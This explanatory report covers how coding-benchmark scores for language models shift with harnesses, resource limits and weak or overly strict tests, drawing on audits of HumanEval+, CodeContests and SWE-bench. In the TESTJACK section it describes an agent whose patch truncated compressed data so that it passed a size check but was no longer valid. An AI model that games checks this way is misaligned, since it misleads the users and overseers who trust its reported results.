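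Familiarity with a benchmark's format can affect scores enough to change how models rank. GPT-Neo 2.7B solved 6.4% of HumanEval problems, less than a quarter of Codex's score. After training on APPS problems, it solved 3.9% of the introductory ones, almost as many as Codex, and 0.57% of the interview ones, four times as many as Codex.

Later models do far better on APPS, but their scores still vary with the difficulty level. GPT-4's score with the CodeChain method was about two-thirds lower on competition problems than on introductory ones. Contest problems can also be easier than other kinds. In the English-language tests by Tokumasu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 18 points higher on AtCoder's second-easiest level than on BigCodeBench's library tasks.

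Newer models' performance is hard to compare across scenarios because developers publish few coding scores. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, point out that GPT-5's model card lists only two coding benchmarks. Scale AI did test GPT-5 on Pro at its high reasoning setting, and it solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of those from private startup code.

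*SWE-Bench Pro* attributes this gap to the difficulty of company code. But GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell to 25.9% when the harness capped each attempt at $2. The paper doesn't say whether this cap applied to the startup tasks. It may well have, because the table for those tasks includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which otherwise appear only in the table of cost-limited runs. In that case, the effect of private code would be about 10 points, not 26.

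Shibaev and colleagues built a more controlled comparison with three tasks from a single repository, Django. In the first, the model writes a missing method from its description. In the second, it completes a method from its first half. In the third, it receives a file with one damaged method and the resulting error report, and must find and repair the method. They also used 341 recent LiveCodeBench problems. Models with extra training on SWE-bench-style repairs generally did no better on these tasks than the models they were based on, even though nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. Training on one of the three Django tasks didn't help with the other two.

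These results suggest that a gain on SWE-bench may not carry over even to other work on the same code. But the repair-trained models had learned to work step by step with tools, and Shibaev and colleagues gave them no tools and only one attempt. The unfamiliar format may have hidden some real improvement, as an unfamiliar format probably did for Codex on APPS.

### Does length itself lower the solve rate?

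Chen and colleagues tested this with artificial problems whose descriptions chained together instructions from a set of 13 simple ones, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each additional instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five more instructions would reduce the rate to about a hundredth of its original value. They argued that a person who can program two such steps in a row can program any number of them.

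In this test, a longer description always meant more operations. Extra words that only clarify the task can raise scores. Zi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored higher when given a 200-word summary of a HumanEval problem than when given a 50-word one. The number of requirements therefore explains Codex's decline better than the number of words does.

Irrelevant code in the prompt also lowered scores, at least in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the same SWE-bench tasks with three limits on how much code the keyword search could add:

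| Limit on input | Share of the needed files found, on average | Claude 2's solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% |

With the longest input, Claude 2 had more of the files it needed but solved about 28 tasks instead of 45. The tasks and the model were the same, so the extra code probably caused the drop. In another run, Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files but cut them down to the lines that the reference solution changed and 15 lines on either side. Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. This is weaker evidence, because the shortened files also showed the model where to edit.

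The amount of text a model has to write can also affect its score. On the same repairs, Claude 2's score fell from 4.8% to 2.2% when it had to reproduce each edited file in full instead of writing a patch.

The effect of a longer solution is harder to measure, because larger changes usually involve harder problems. In Verified, tasks with longer estimated repair times also have longer reference solutions. In Pro, models did much worse as the number of files in the fix increased. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the tasks with fixes in ten or more files, while open models solved almost none. That group has only about 20 to 30 tasks, though, so 10% is two or three tasks. A fix across ten files may also require more knowledge of the project than a fix in one, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

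All-or-nothing scoring also lowers scores on long tasks. If a task has ten independent parts and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 35% of the time. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents of mid-2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The tasks are also more varied and complex than ordinary repairs, so length is only one possible reason for the low scores.

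Comparisons between benchmarks are even less clear. *SWE-Bench Pro* contrasts scores of about 23% on Pro with over 70% on Verified and concludes that complex, realistic work is much harder for models. Pro's fixes are longer. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI agents, found an average of about 17 changed lines in its sample of Verified, against 107 in Pro. But Pro also covers more programming languages and different projects, and the 23% comes from runs with the $2 limit. Without that limit, the best models scored above 40%.

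Half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes have had years to enter models' training data. Benchmarks with longer tasks tend to be newer, so models may score lower on them partly because fewer of the solutions were in their training data.

### The harness as part of the test

In 2023, a SWE-bench harness only had to assemble a prompt and apply a patch. Today the model usually works as an agent that runs a command or edits a file, receives the result, and selects its next action, often for dozens of turns. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, determines which tools the model has, what it receives after each action, and when it has to stop.

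Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such setup. The model can run terminal commands and has two tools for editing files, but it has no internet access. The harness deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, and the prompt tells the model not to change the tests. After each turn, the harness reports how many tokens remain, and a model that exceeds its limit has to submit whatever it has. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly, so its earlier results aren't comparable with its later ones.

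Several evaluators have run the same model in two harnesses. The table includes results from Brand and Denain, the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a leaderboard for tasks that agents carry out on the command line.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verified | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
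| Claude 3.7 | Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom harness) | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex CLI) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pro | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex CLI) | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex CLI) | CAIS |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.5% (Terminus 2) | 83.8% (Claude Code) | Snorkel AI |

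The DeepSeek figures are the least comparable, because Epoch AI measured one and DeepSeek reported the other. The CAIS figures are more reliable, since CAIS ran both harnesses. Terminus-2 gives a model only a terminal, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.4 led its nano version by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex CLI. Claude Fable 5's two scores are close enough that their margins of error, 2.3 points each, overlap.

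The harness can also reverse a ranking. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on Pro, six points more than GPT-5.4. In the scores the developers reported, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%.

No harness is best for every benchmark. On Verified, where most fixes are small, GPT-4o scored higher with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps, than with SWE-agent. *SWE-Bench Pro* found that Agentless struggled with edits to several files and used SWE-agent instead. But SWE-agent may have been a poor fit for GPT-5. In the cost-limited runs, GPT-5 failed 541 tasks, and in 394 of those it never submitted a patch. An AI judge attributed 380 of these to incorrect tool use.

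Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same simple harness, but to find out the most a model can do, they need the product its developer built for it. Epoch AI recommends choosing according to the purpose of the test. SWE-bench has a main leaderboard that compares whole systems and a separate one in which every model gets only a terminal. Even a shared harness isn't neutral, because a model may have trained with different tools.

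### Limits on cost, time and memory

A spending limit affects some models more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, a $2 limit lowered GPT-5's score from 41.8% to 25.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 42.7% to 17.6%, which moved GPT-5 from one point behind to eight points ahead. All of these runs had a maximum of 50 turns, and *SWE-Bench Pro* mentions no difference between them other than the cost limit.

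Limits can also distort measures of progress. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the best scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at its medium setting with the $2 limit. Models improved a great deal, but if the later runs had no such limit, part of the 57-point rise came from removing it.

Memory and computing power are less obvious limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested their effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system originally treated these amounts as strict maximums and stopped any attempt that exceeded them, even briefly. The researchers then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict maximums to no limit.

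Without a resource limit, the model solved 6 percentage points more of the tasks than under the strict limit. As the limit rose to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the solve rate didn't change significantly. Most of the attempts that the system had stopped would have failed anyway. When the limit was then removed, errors fell by only 1.6 points, while the solve rate rose by almost 4 because the model could solve tasks in ways that the lower limits had ruled out.

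For example, one task is to fit a statistical model to data. Some language models start by installing several large Python libraries and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library and stay within the memory limit. Tight limits therefore favor models that use resources sparingly, while generous limits favor models that can make good use of large tools.

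The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score with five times the usual memory was only 1.54 points higher. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but didn't measure this.

Benchmark maintainers have begun to change their limits in response. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions to finish. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set new limits and gives agents eight hours per task. The leading models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens over its full run, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers now release a new major version whenever they change an agent's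 resources, and they rerun the models instead of carrying over old scores.

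## How many tests does it take to catch wrong programs?

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that finds these elements and sorts them correctly, but then turns the sorted list into a set, which in Python has no fixed order. In outline:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    common_elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
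    return list(set(common_elements))      # the order can change here
```

The program returns the correct answer, [2, 3, 4], for one of the original tests, [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], but only by luck. Python places each number in a small set according to its remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in ascending order, but 8, with a remainder of 0, comes first. When Liu and colleagues gave the program [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returned [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

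A wrong program that passes all the tests is a false acceptance, and it raises the model's score. Adding tests can reduce false acceptances, but a few well-chosen tests can catch nearly as many wrong programs as several hundred.

### How many accepted programs are wrong?

For each benchmark, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests, and checked one passing program per problem by hand.

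| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The raw version of CodeContests has only the tests that Li and colleagues could collect. For the final version, they generated more by slightly changing existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters in a string. They also removed evaluation problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always prints YES might have passed. The fall from 62% to 4% therefore comes partly from better tests and partly from removing problems that were hard to test.

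APPS has more tests than HumanEval but did worse in this check, partly because the model had far more attempts at each problem. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and each of its wrong programs has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests. With 200 programs, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that at least one will. The problem then counts as solved and enters the sample that Li and colleagues checked.

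The percentages in the table are therefore not error rates for a single attempt. A model that writes one program per problem could have a much smaller share of wrong programs among those that pass. The samples are also small, and the 4% for CodeContests is two programs out of 50.

### How EvalPlus adds tests

To turn HumanEval into HumanEval+, EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate difficult new ones. This gives about 30 starting inputs, or seeds, per problem.

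ChatGPT is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs, so EvalPlus makes the rest by changing the seeds. It repeatedly picks an input at random and alters it according to its type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and adds, removes or repeats an item in a list. The same rules apply to items inside a list. For example, if a seed for problem 58 were the two lists [6, 7, 1] and [6, 8, 1], raising the 7 by 1 would give the input that exposes ChatGPT's error. EvalPlus adds each valid new input to the pool, so later changes can build on it. The target is 1,000 new inputs per problem, with a time limit of one hour.

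Some changes produce inputs that the problem doesn't allow, such as a negative length. To filter these out, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions called contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract such as `assert n > 0` stops the program if the input doesn't meet the condition.

EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares their outputs. The outputs must match exactly, except for a small tolerance on decimal numbers. Nobody has to write expected answers by hand, but the result depends on the reference solution being correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions because some contained errors.

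When each model wrote one program per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and beat it by only two problems on the new ones.

The paper's abstract says that scores fall by "up-to 19.3-28.9%". These figures are percentages of the original scores, not percentage points. CodeGen-16B's score, for instance, fell 6.1 points, from 32.9% to 26.8%, which the paper reports as an 18.5% reduction. GPT-4 lost 12.2 points, the most of any model.

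### How test errors change a score

Two kinds of test error affect a solve rate. Let a be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and r the share of correct programs that they reject. If a model writes one program per problem, its score is

observed = true × (1 − r) + (1 − true) × a,

where "true" is the share of its programs that are actually correct. The first part counts the correct programs that pass, and the second counts the wrong ones that pass.

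Suppose a model's programs are correct for 60% of problems, and the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 5% of correct ones. Correct programs contribute 60 × 0.95 = 57 points and wrong ones 40 × 0.20 = 8 points, so the model scores 65%. A weaker model that is correct for only 20% of problems gets 19 points from correct programs and 16 from wrong ones, so it scores 35%. The scores differ by 30 points, although the models' true accuracies differ by 40.

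In general, if a and r are the same for both models, the measured difference is the real difference times 1 − r − a, which is 0.75 here. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a single test, as the pass rate of correct programs minus the pass rate of wrong ones. A test that every program passes scores zero, so adding more tests like it doesn't help.

In the example, wrong programs account for 8 of the stronger model's 65 points (12%) and 16 of the weaker model's 35 (46%), although both models faced the same tests. A check of accepted programs, like the one by Li and colleagues, therefore reflects the model as well as the tests.

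Solving the formula for the true rate gives

true = (observed − a) / (1 − r − a).

This could correct a published score, but only if a and r are known for that particular model. The EvalPlus results suggest that a varies a great deal. The table below treats the HumanEval+ verdicts as correct and counts how many of each model's wrong programs the original tests had accepted:

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted by the original tests | a |
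|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 60 | 16 | 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 94 | 15 | 16% |
| StarCoder | 116 | 8 | 7% |

Many of StarCoder's wrong programs probably failed on ordinary inputs, so almost any test would catch them. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them affected only unusual inputs. As a result, the original tests exaggerated GPT-4's lead over StarCoder, which was 54 points on HumanEval and 47 on HumanEval+. This is the opposite of what happened in the example, where *a* was the same for both models.

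### Why the choice of tests matters more than the number

Running 764 tests per problem takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a much smaller set that would work nearly as well. They tried three ways to choose which tests to keep. The first keeps enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs. The second makes copies of the reference solution, each with one small deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `<=`, and keeps enough tests to catch every bug that the full set catches. The third keeps enough tests to catch the wrong programs that other models have written. In each case, a simple algorithm repeatedly adds the test that covers the most remaining branches, bugs or wrong programs. The final set combines all three methods.

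| Test suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% |
| Chosen by branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Chosen by deliberate bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 32.9% |
| Chosen by other models' errors | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| All three combined | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

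The small suites include the original tests, so the combined version adds only six or seven per problem. These tests account for 10.4 of the 12.2 points that GPT-4 lost on the full suite. When choosing the tests for each model, Liu and colleagues left out that model's own wrong programs, so the tests weren't chosen using the errors they had to catch.

However, choosing these tests required first generating hundreds of others and running many models' programs on them. The small suite also missed a few errors by GPT-4 and ChatGPT but none by StarCoder, perhaps because stronger models make mistakes that other models don't. A suite chosen this way may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

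Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, give a mathematical limit on the number of tests needed. For each problem, they make a table with one row per wrong program and one column per test, and write 1 where the program fails the test and 0 where it passes. Their example has four programs and four tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
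| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2. The other three columns are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, so the table has a rank of 3. The rank is an upper limit on how many tests it takes to catch all these programs. If we choose as many independent columns as the rank allows, every other column is a combination of them. A program that passes all the chosen tests has only zeros in those columns. Any combination of zeros is zero, so the program also passes every other test. The chosen tests therefore catch every program that the full suite catches.

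Luo and colleagues say that test 3 adds nothing once tests 1 and 2 are in the suite, but a smaller suite of only tests 3 and 4 would catch all four wrong programs. A third test is needed only if the suite must also distinguish the three patterns of failure.

Luo and colleagues applied this method to problems from major programming competitions. The rank was usually below 20, but close to 30 for some problems. But the limit covers only the wrong programs and tests already in the table. A program with a new kind of error may pass every chosen test, and even every test in the original suite.

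The same paper shows that a test suite's estimated quality depends heavily on the wrong programs used to measure it. Many wrong programs for a problem share the same simple mistake, so a suite can catch most of them while missing rarer errors. On 100 problems, tests that Claude 4 generated by one method caught nearly all of the wrong programs. When Luo and colleagues kept only a varied selection of those programs, with few repeated errors, tests generated by the same method caught just over half.

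*AetherCode* (2025) introduces a contest benchmark whose tests combine automatic generation with work by experts. It reports that these tests accept every correct program in its collection and reject every wrong one. The tests could still miss errors in a new model's programs, which are outside that collection.

### More tests for contest problems

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *OJBench* from 232 problems set in Chinese and international programming contests. They ran models' programs on increasing numbers of its tests and found that every model's score fell, including those of strong models at the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program has to pass every test, so adding tests can never raise its score. It is more useful to know how quickly the scores stop falling, because after that point further tests of the same kind catch few additional errors. *OJBench* has an average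 of 31.8 tests per problem, less than a sixth as many as CodeContests, but they come from the contest organizers.

For most contest problems, the organizers' tests aren't public, so researchers have to generate their own. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tests in CodeContests. For each problem, a language model writes a program that generates inputs meant to expose mistakes contestants might make. This program can produce inputs too large for a model to write out directly, such as a network with a million points. A second program, also written by a model, checks that each input follows the problem's rules.

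To compare the two sets of tests, the team ran 1.72 million contest submissions with known official verdicts. They counted the problems for which the tests accepted at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Over 80% more problems met this standard with an average of 25 new tests per problem than with the original 101, and almost twice as many did with 98 new tests. Much of the improvement came from accepting correct programs that the original tests had rejected, so these figures don't show how many more wrong programs the new tests caught.

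*CodeContests-O* (2026) found that the original CodeContests tests rejected 81.5% of wrong programs, and larger versions of *CodeContests+* rejected about 89%. However, generating more tests also caused more correct programs to fail. The *CodeContests-O* tests, which were revised over several rounds using feedback on how well they worked, rejected 90.9% of wrong programs.

These results imply that the original CodeContests tests accept 18.5% of wrong programs. The 4% that Li and colleagues found is a different measure, the share of passing programs that were wrong. Li and colleagues also checked only problems from the evaluation part of CodeContests, which have about twice as many tests as the training problems, and they counted slow programs separately.

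### Slow programs and time limits

Li and colleagues checked programs that the final CodeContests tests had accepted and found that 42% gave correct answers but were too slow or used too much memory for the contest. Generating more tests by making small changes to short inputs does little to catch slow programs, because the new inputs are usually short too, and even a slow method finishes in time on them.

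Large test inputs don't always expose a slow program, either. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree, a network that branches out from a single root. The task is to add up the distances from every point to the root, and a simple program might trace each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, a typical path has only about a dozen steps, so the program needs roughly a million steps. If the points form a single chain, it needs about five billion. A thousand large random trees might therefore all fail to catch a program that one chain would catch.

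HARDTESTGEN uses a language model to generate several kinds of input for each problem. The model writes some small inputs directly and writes programs to generate larger random ones. For problems with answers such as YES or NO, it writes a separate generator for each answer, so that the tests include both. It also describes programs that would be wrong or too slow, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

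He and colleagues tested this on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using official tests or contest websites to check which were correct. When they used only the small inputs, 42% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding the larger random inputs and the inputs for each answer raised this to 65%, and adding the inputs aimed at wrong or slow programs raised it to 79%. With the CodeContests tests, 52% of the programs that passed were correct. The additional inputs caused less than 1% more of the correct programs to fail.

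The new tests' advantage was smaller for stronger programmers. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed the new tests, 93% were correct, compared with 85% of those that passed the CodeContests tests. For programs written by people, the figures were 79% and 78%, slightly below the 81% for TACO, an older dataset. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers more often write correct but slow programs. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's. Part of the difference between Qwen and GPT-4o must also come from how many of their programs were correct before testing, as in the two-model example above.

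Models are not yet very good at finding inputs that expose slow programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests by GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit. All 15 models in its results table did worse on slow programs.

The time limit also has to suit the number of tests. HumanEval's original harness allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together, which is too little for some problems with hundreds of tests. EvalPlus instead gives each test its own limit of four times the reference solution's runtime or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. A very efficient reference solution can therefore make the limit strict, even if the prompt doesn't mention speed.

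Strict limits can also favor faster programming languages. On *OJBench*, o4-mini solved 46.1% of the problems in C++ and 33.3% in Python. In the paper's results, only 9 of 20 reasoning models did better in C++, although the paper says that most did. Several smaller models did much worse in C++, presumably because they weren't as good at writing it.

### Tests for software repairs

Weak tests still affect the scores of recent coding agents. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,487 patches, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, that had passed all the tests in one of five benchmarks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 divided each task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the patch might not meet, and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked whether the task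 description required the behavior being tested.

The audit found that 34.4% of the patches were wrong, which lowered the overall solve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One of the benchmarks, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks written from scratch. In one task, a patch had to store data in compressed form, and the tests checked that the result was smaller than another file. The agent's patch cut off the end of the compressed data when it was too long, so the data passed the size check but was no longer a valid compressed file.

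These are the results for the three largest benchmarks. The last column is the a of the formula, calculated from the paper's counts on the assumption that every patch that failed the original tests was wrong:

| Benchmark | Solve rate before the audit | Solve rate after | Share of accepted patches that were wrong | Share of wrong patches accepted (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
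| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |

Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE did worse than SWE-bench Verified even though its tests were written to avoid such weaknesses. But judging by the last column, the tests in all three benchmarks seem about equally good at catching wrong patches. A larger share of DeepSWE's accepted patches are wrong mainly because its tasks are harder, so agents submit more wrong patches and fewer correct ones. If some of the patches that failed were correct, a would be higher than the table shows.

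Adding tests in advance helped much less. Yao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS, which strengthens each task's tests before any patches are examined, on DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks. It caught only 9.9% of the patches their audit had found wrong. Many errors depend on how a particular patch works, which makes them hard to predict from the task alone.

Writing new tests for every patch is expensive, and it means different models get different tests. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the wrong patches for about 15% of the cost, but only about half of the patches it rejected also failed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to task descriptions that are unclear about whether a patch needs the tested behavior.

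## When do tests reject correct programs?

A false rejection happens when a program does what the problem asks but fails the tests. False rejections lower the model's score and have three common causes. The reference solution may be wrong, which makes the tests' expected answers wrong. A test may require a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as the exact text of an error message. Or a test may check for behavior that the prompt never mentions.

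### A wrong reference solution

While building HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every HumanEval problem and compared its outputs with those of the original reference solution. They found 18 faulty reference solutions, 11% of the benchmark. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

In problem 124, the task is to check whether a date is valid. To catch bad dates in the four months with 30 days, the reference solution returns False when this condition is true:

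```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

A day above 30 should make the condition true only in those four months. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, just as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic, so it reads the condition like this:

```python
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

For 12-31-1999, the part in parentheses is false because December isn't in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function returns False. The function rejects the 31st of every month that has one. Moving the parentheses fixes the error: `month in [4,6,9,11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)`. The condition for months with 31 days has the same flaw, but it causes no errors there because no month is longer.

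None of HumanEval's original tests exposed this error, so it didn't cause correct programs to fail. HumanEval+, however, uses the reference solution's output as the expected answer to each new test. If a new test had used 12-31-1999, its expected answer would have been False, and every correct program would have failed it. Liu and colleagues therefore had to repair the reference solutions before adding tests.

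Their filter for invalid inputs also prevents false rejections, because the reference solution's output for an input that the problem rules out is arbitrary.

### A detail the prompt leaves open

The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to confirm that one human fix worked, not to accept every possible one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` argument. A developer might reasonably fix this by making the argument work. The project's developers instead decided to phase out the argument and show users a warning, and the test requires the exact text of that warning, including two version numbers. They settled on the text in a discussion that the model can't see.

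A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a similar problem. The issue is a request for pylint's class diagrams to show the types that programmers write in their code. The human fix includes a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions fail with an import error because the name isn't in the issue. The error stops the tests in that file before they check any diagrams.

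Tests sometimes reject a program over a detail that makes no difference to users. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a username field on a login form should again show its maximum length. The test requires the code to store the number 255. One failed patch stored the text "255", which produces the same web page. When Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the page, 22 of 23 previously failed patches passed.

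### Behavior the prompt never mentions

SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function `nthroot_mod` that looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. One SWE-bench task is based on a report that the function can miss the solution 0. For example, if a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, then 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17.

The human pull request fixed this issue and two others in the same function, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The task's prompt contains only the issue about 0, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

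OpenAI first called this fault "wide tests" and later "underspecified prompts". Both names fit, because maintainers could fix such a task either by removing the extra tests or by adding the missing requirements to the prompt.

### How common are these faults in SWE-bench?

When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, 93 reviewers rated the severity of faults in each task's tests and issue text from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave either part a 2 or 3. By this cautious rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had issue text that was too vague. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults.

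GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Verified's larger share of easy tasks doesn't fully explain the increase. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed tasks that were nearly impossible to pass.

The screening missed some flawed tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too strict about details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

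The audit covered 138 tasks that models frequently failed, not a random sample. Models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, so this set will contain a larger share of such tasks than the full benchmark does. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500, and didn't examine the other 362.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their prompts, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then examined each one in its repository, where they could run the tests and look for nearby code that clarified unclear details. After several such passes, a researcher made the final decision on each task. This agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks.

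Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own opinion before reading the automated analysis. Their review put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of Pro. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

*SWE-Bench Pro* had said that people verified all of its tasks and added enough context to make them solvable. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra (2026) objects to this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

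### What independent audits found

Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the prompt and tests for each task, without the repository or the reference solution. They asked each model whether the tests would accept every reasonable fix that a competent developer might write after reading only the prompt. They counted a task as too strict if both models answered no.

The method was first tried on 206 tasks whose tests earlier evidence had shown to be either too strict or acceptable. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks with acceptable tests. These were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks. All the tasks with acceptable tests came from Verified, so the false alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

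*SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model, followed by human review, to select tasks with good tests for a new benchmark. It rated the tests from 0 to 100 and set a minimum of 80. Three of the 113 DeepSWE tasks and 270 of the 731 Pro tasks scored below that.

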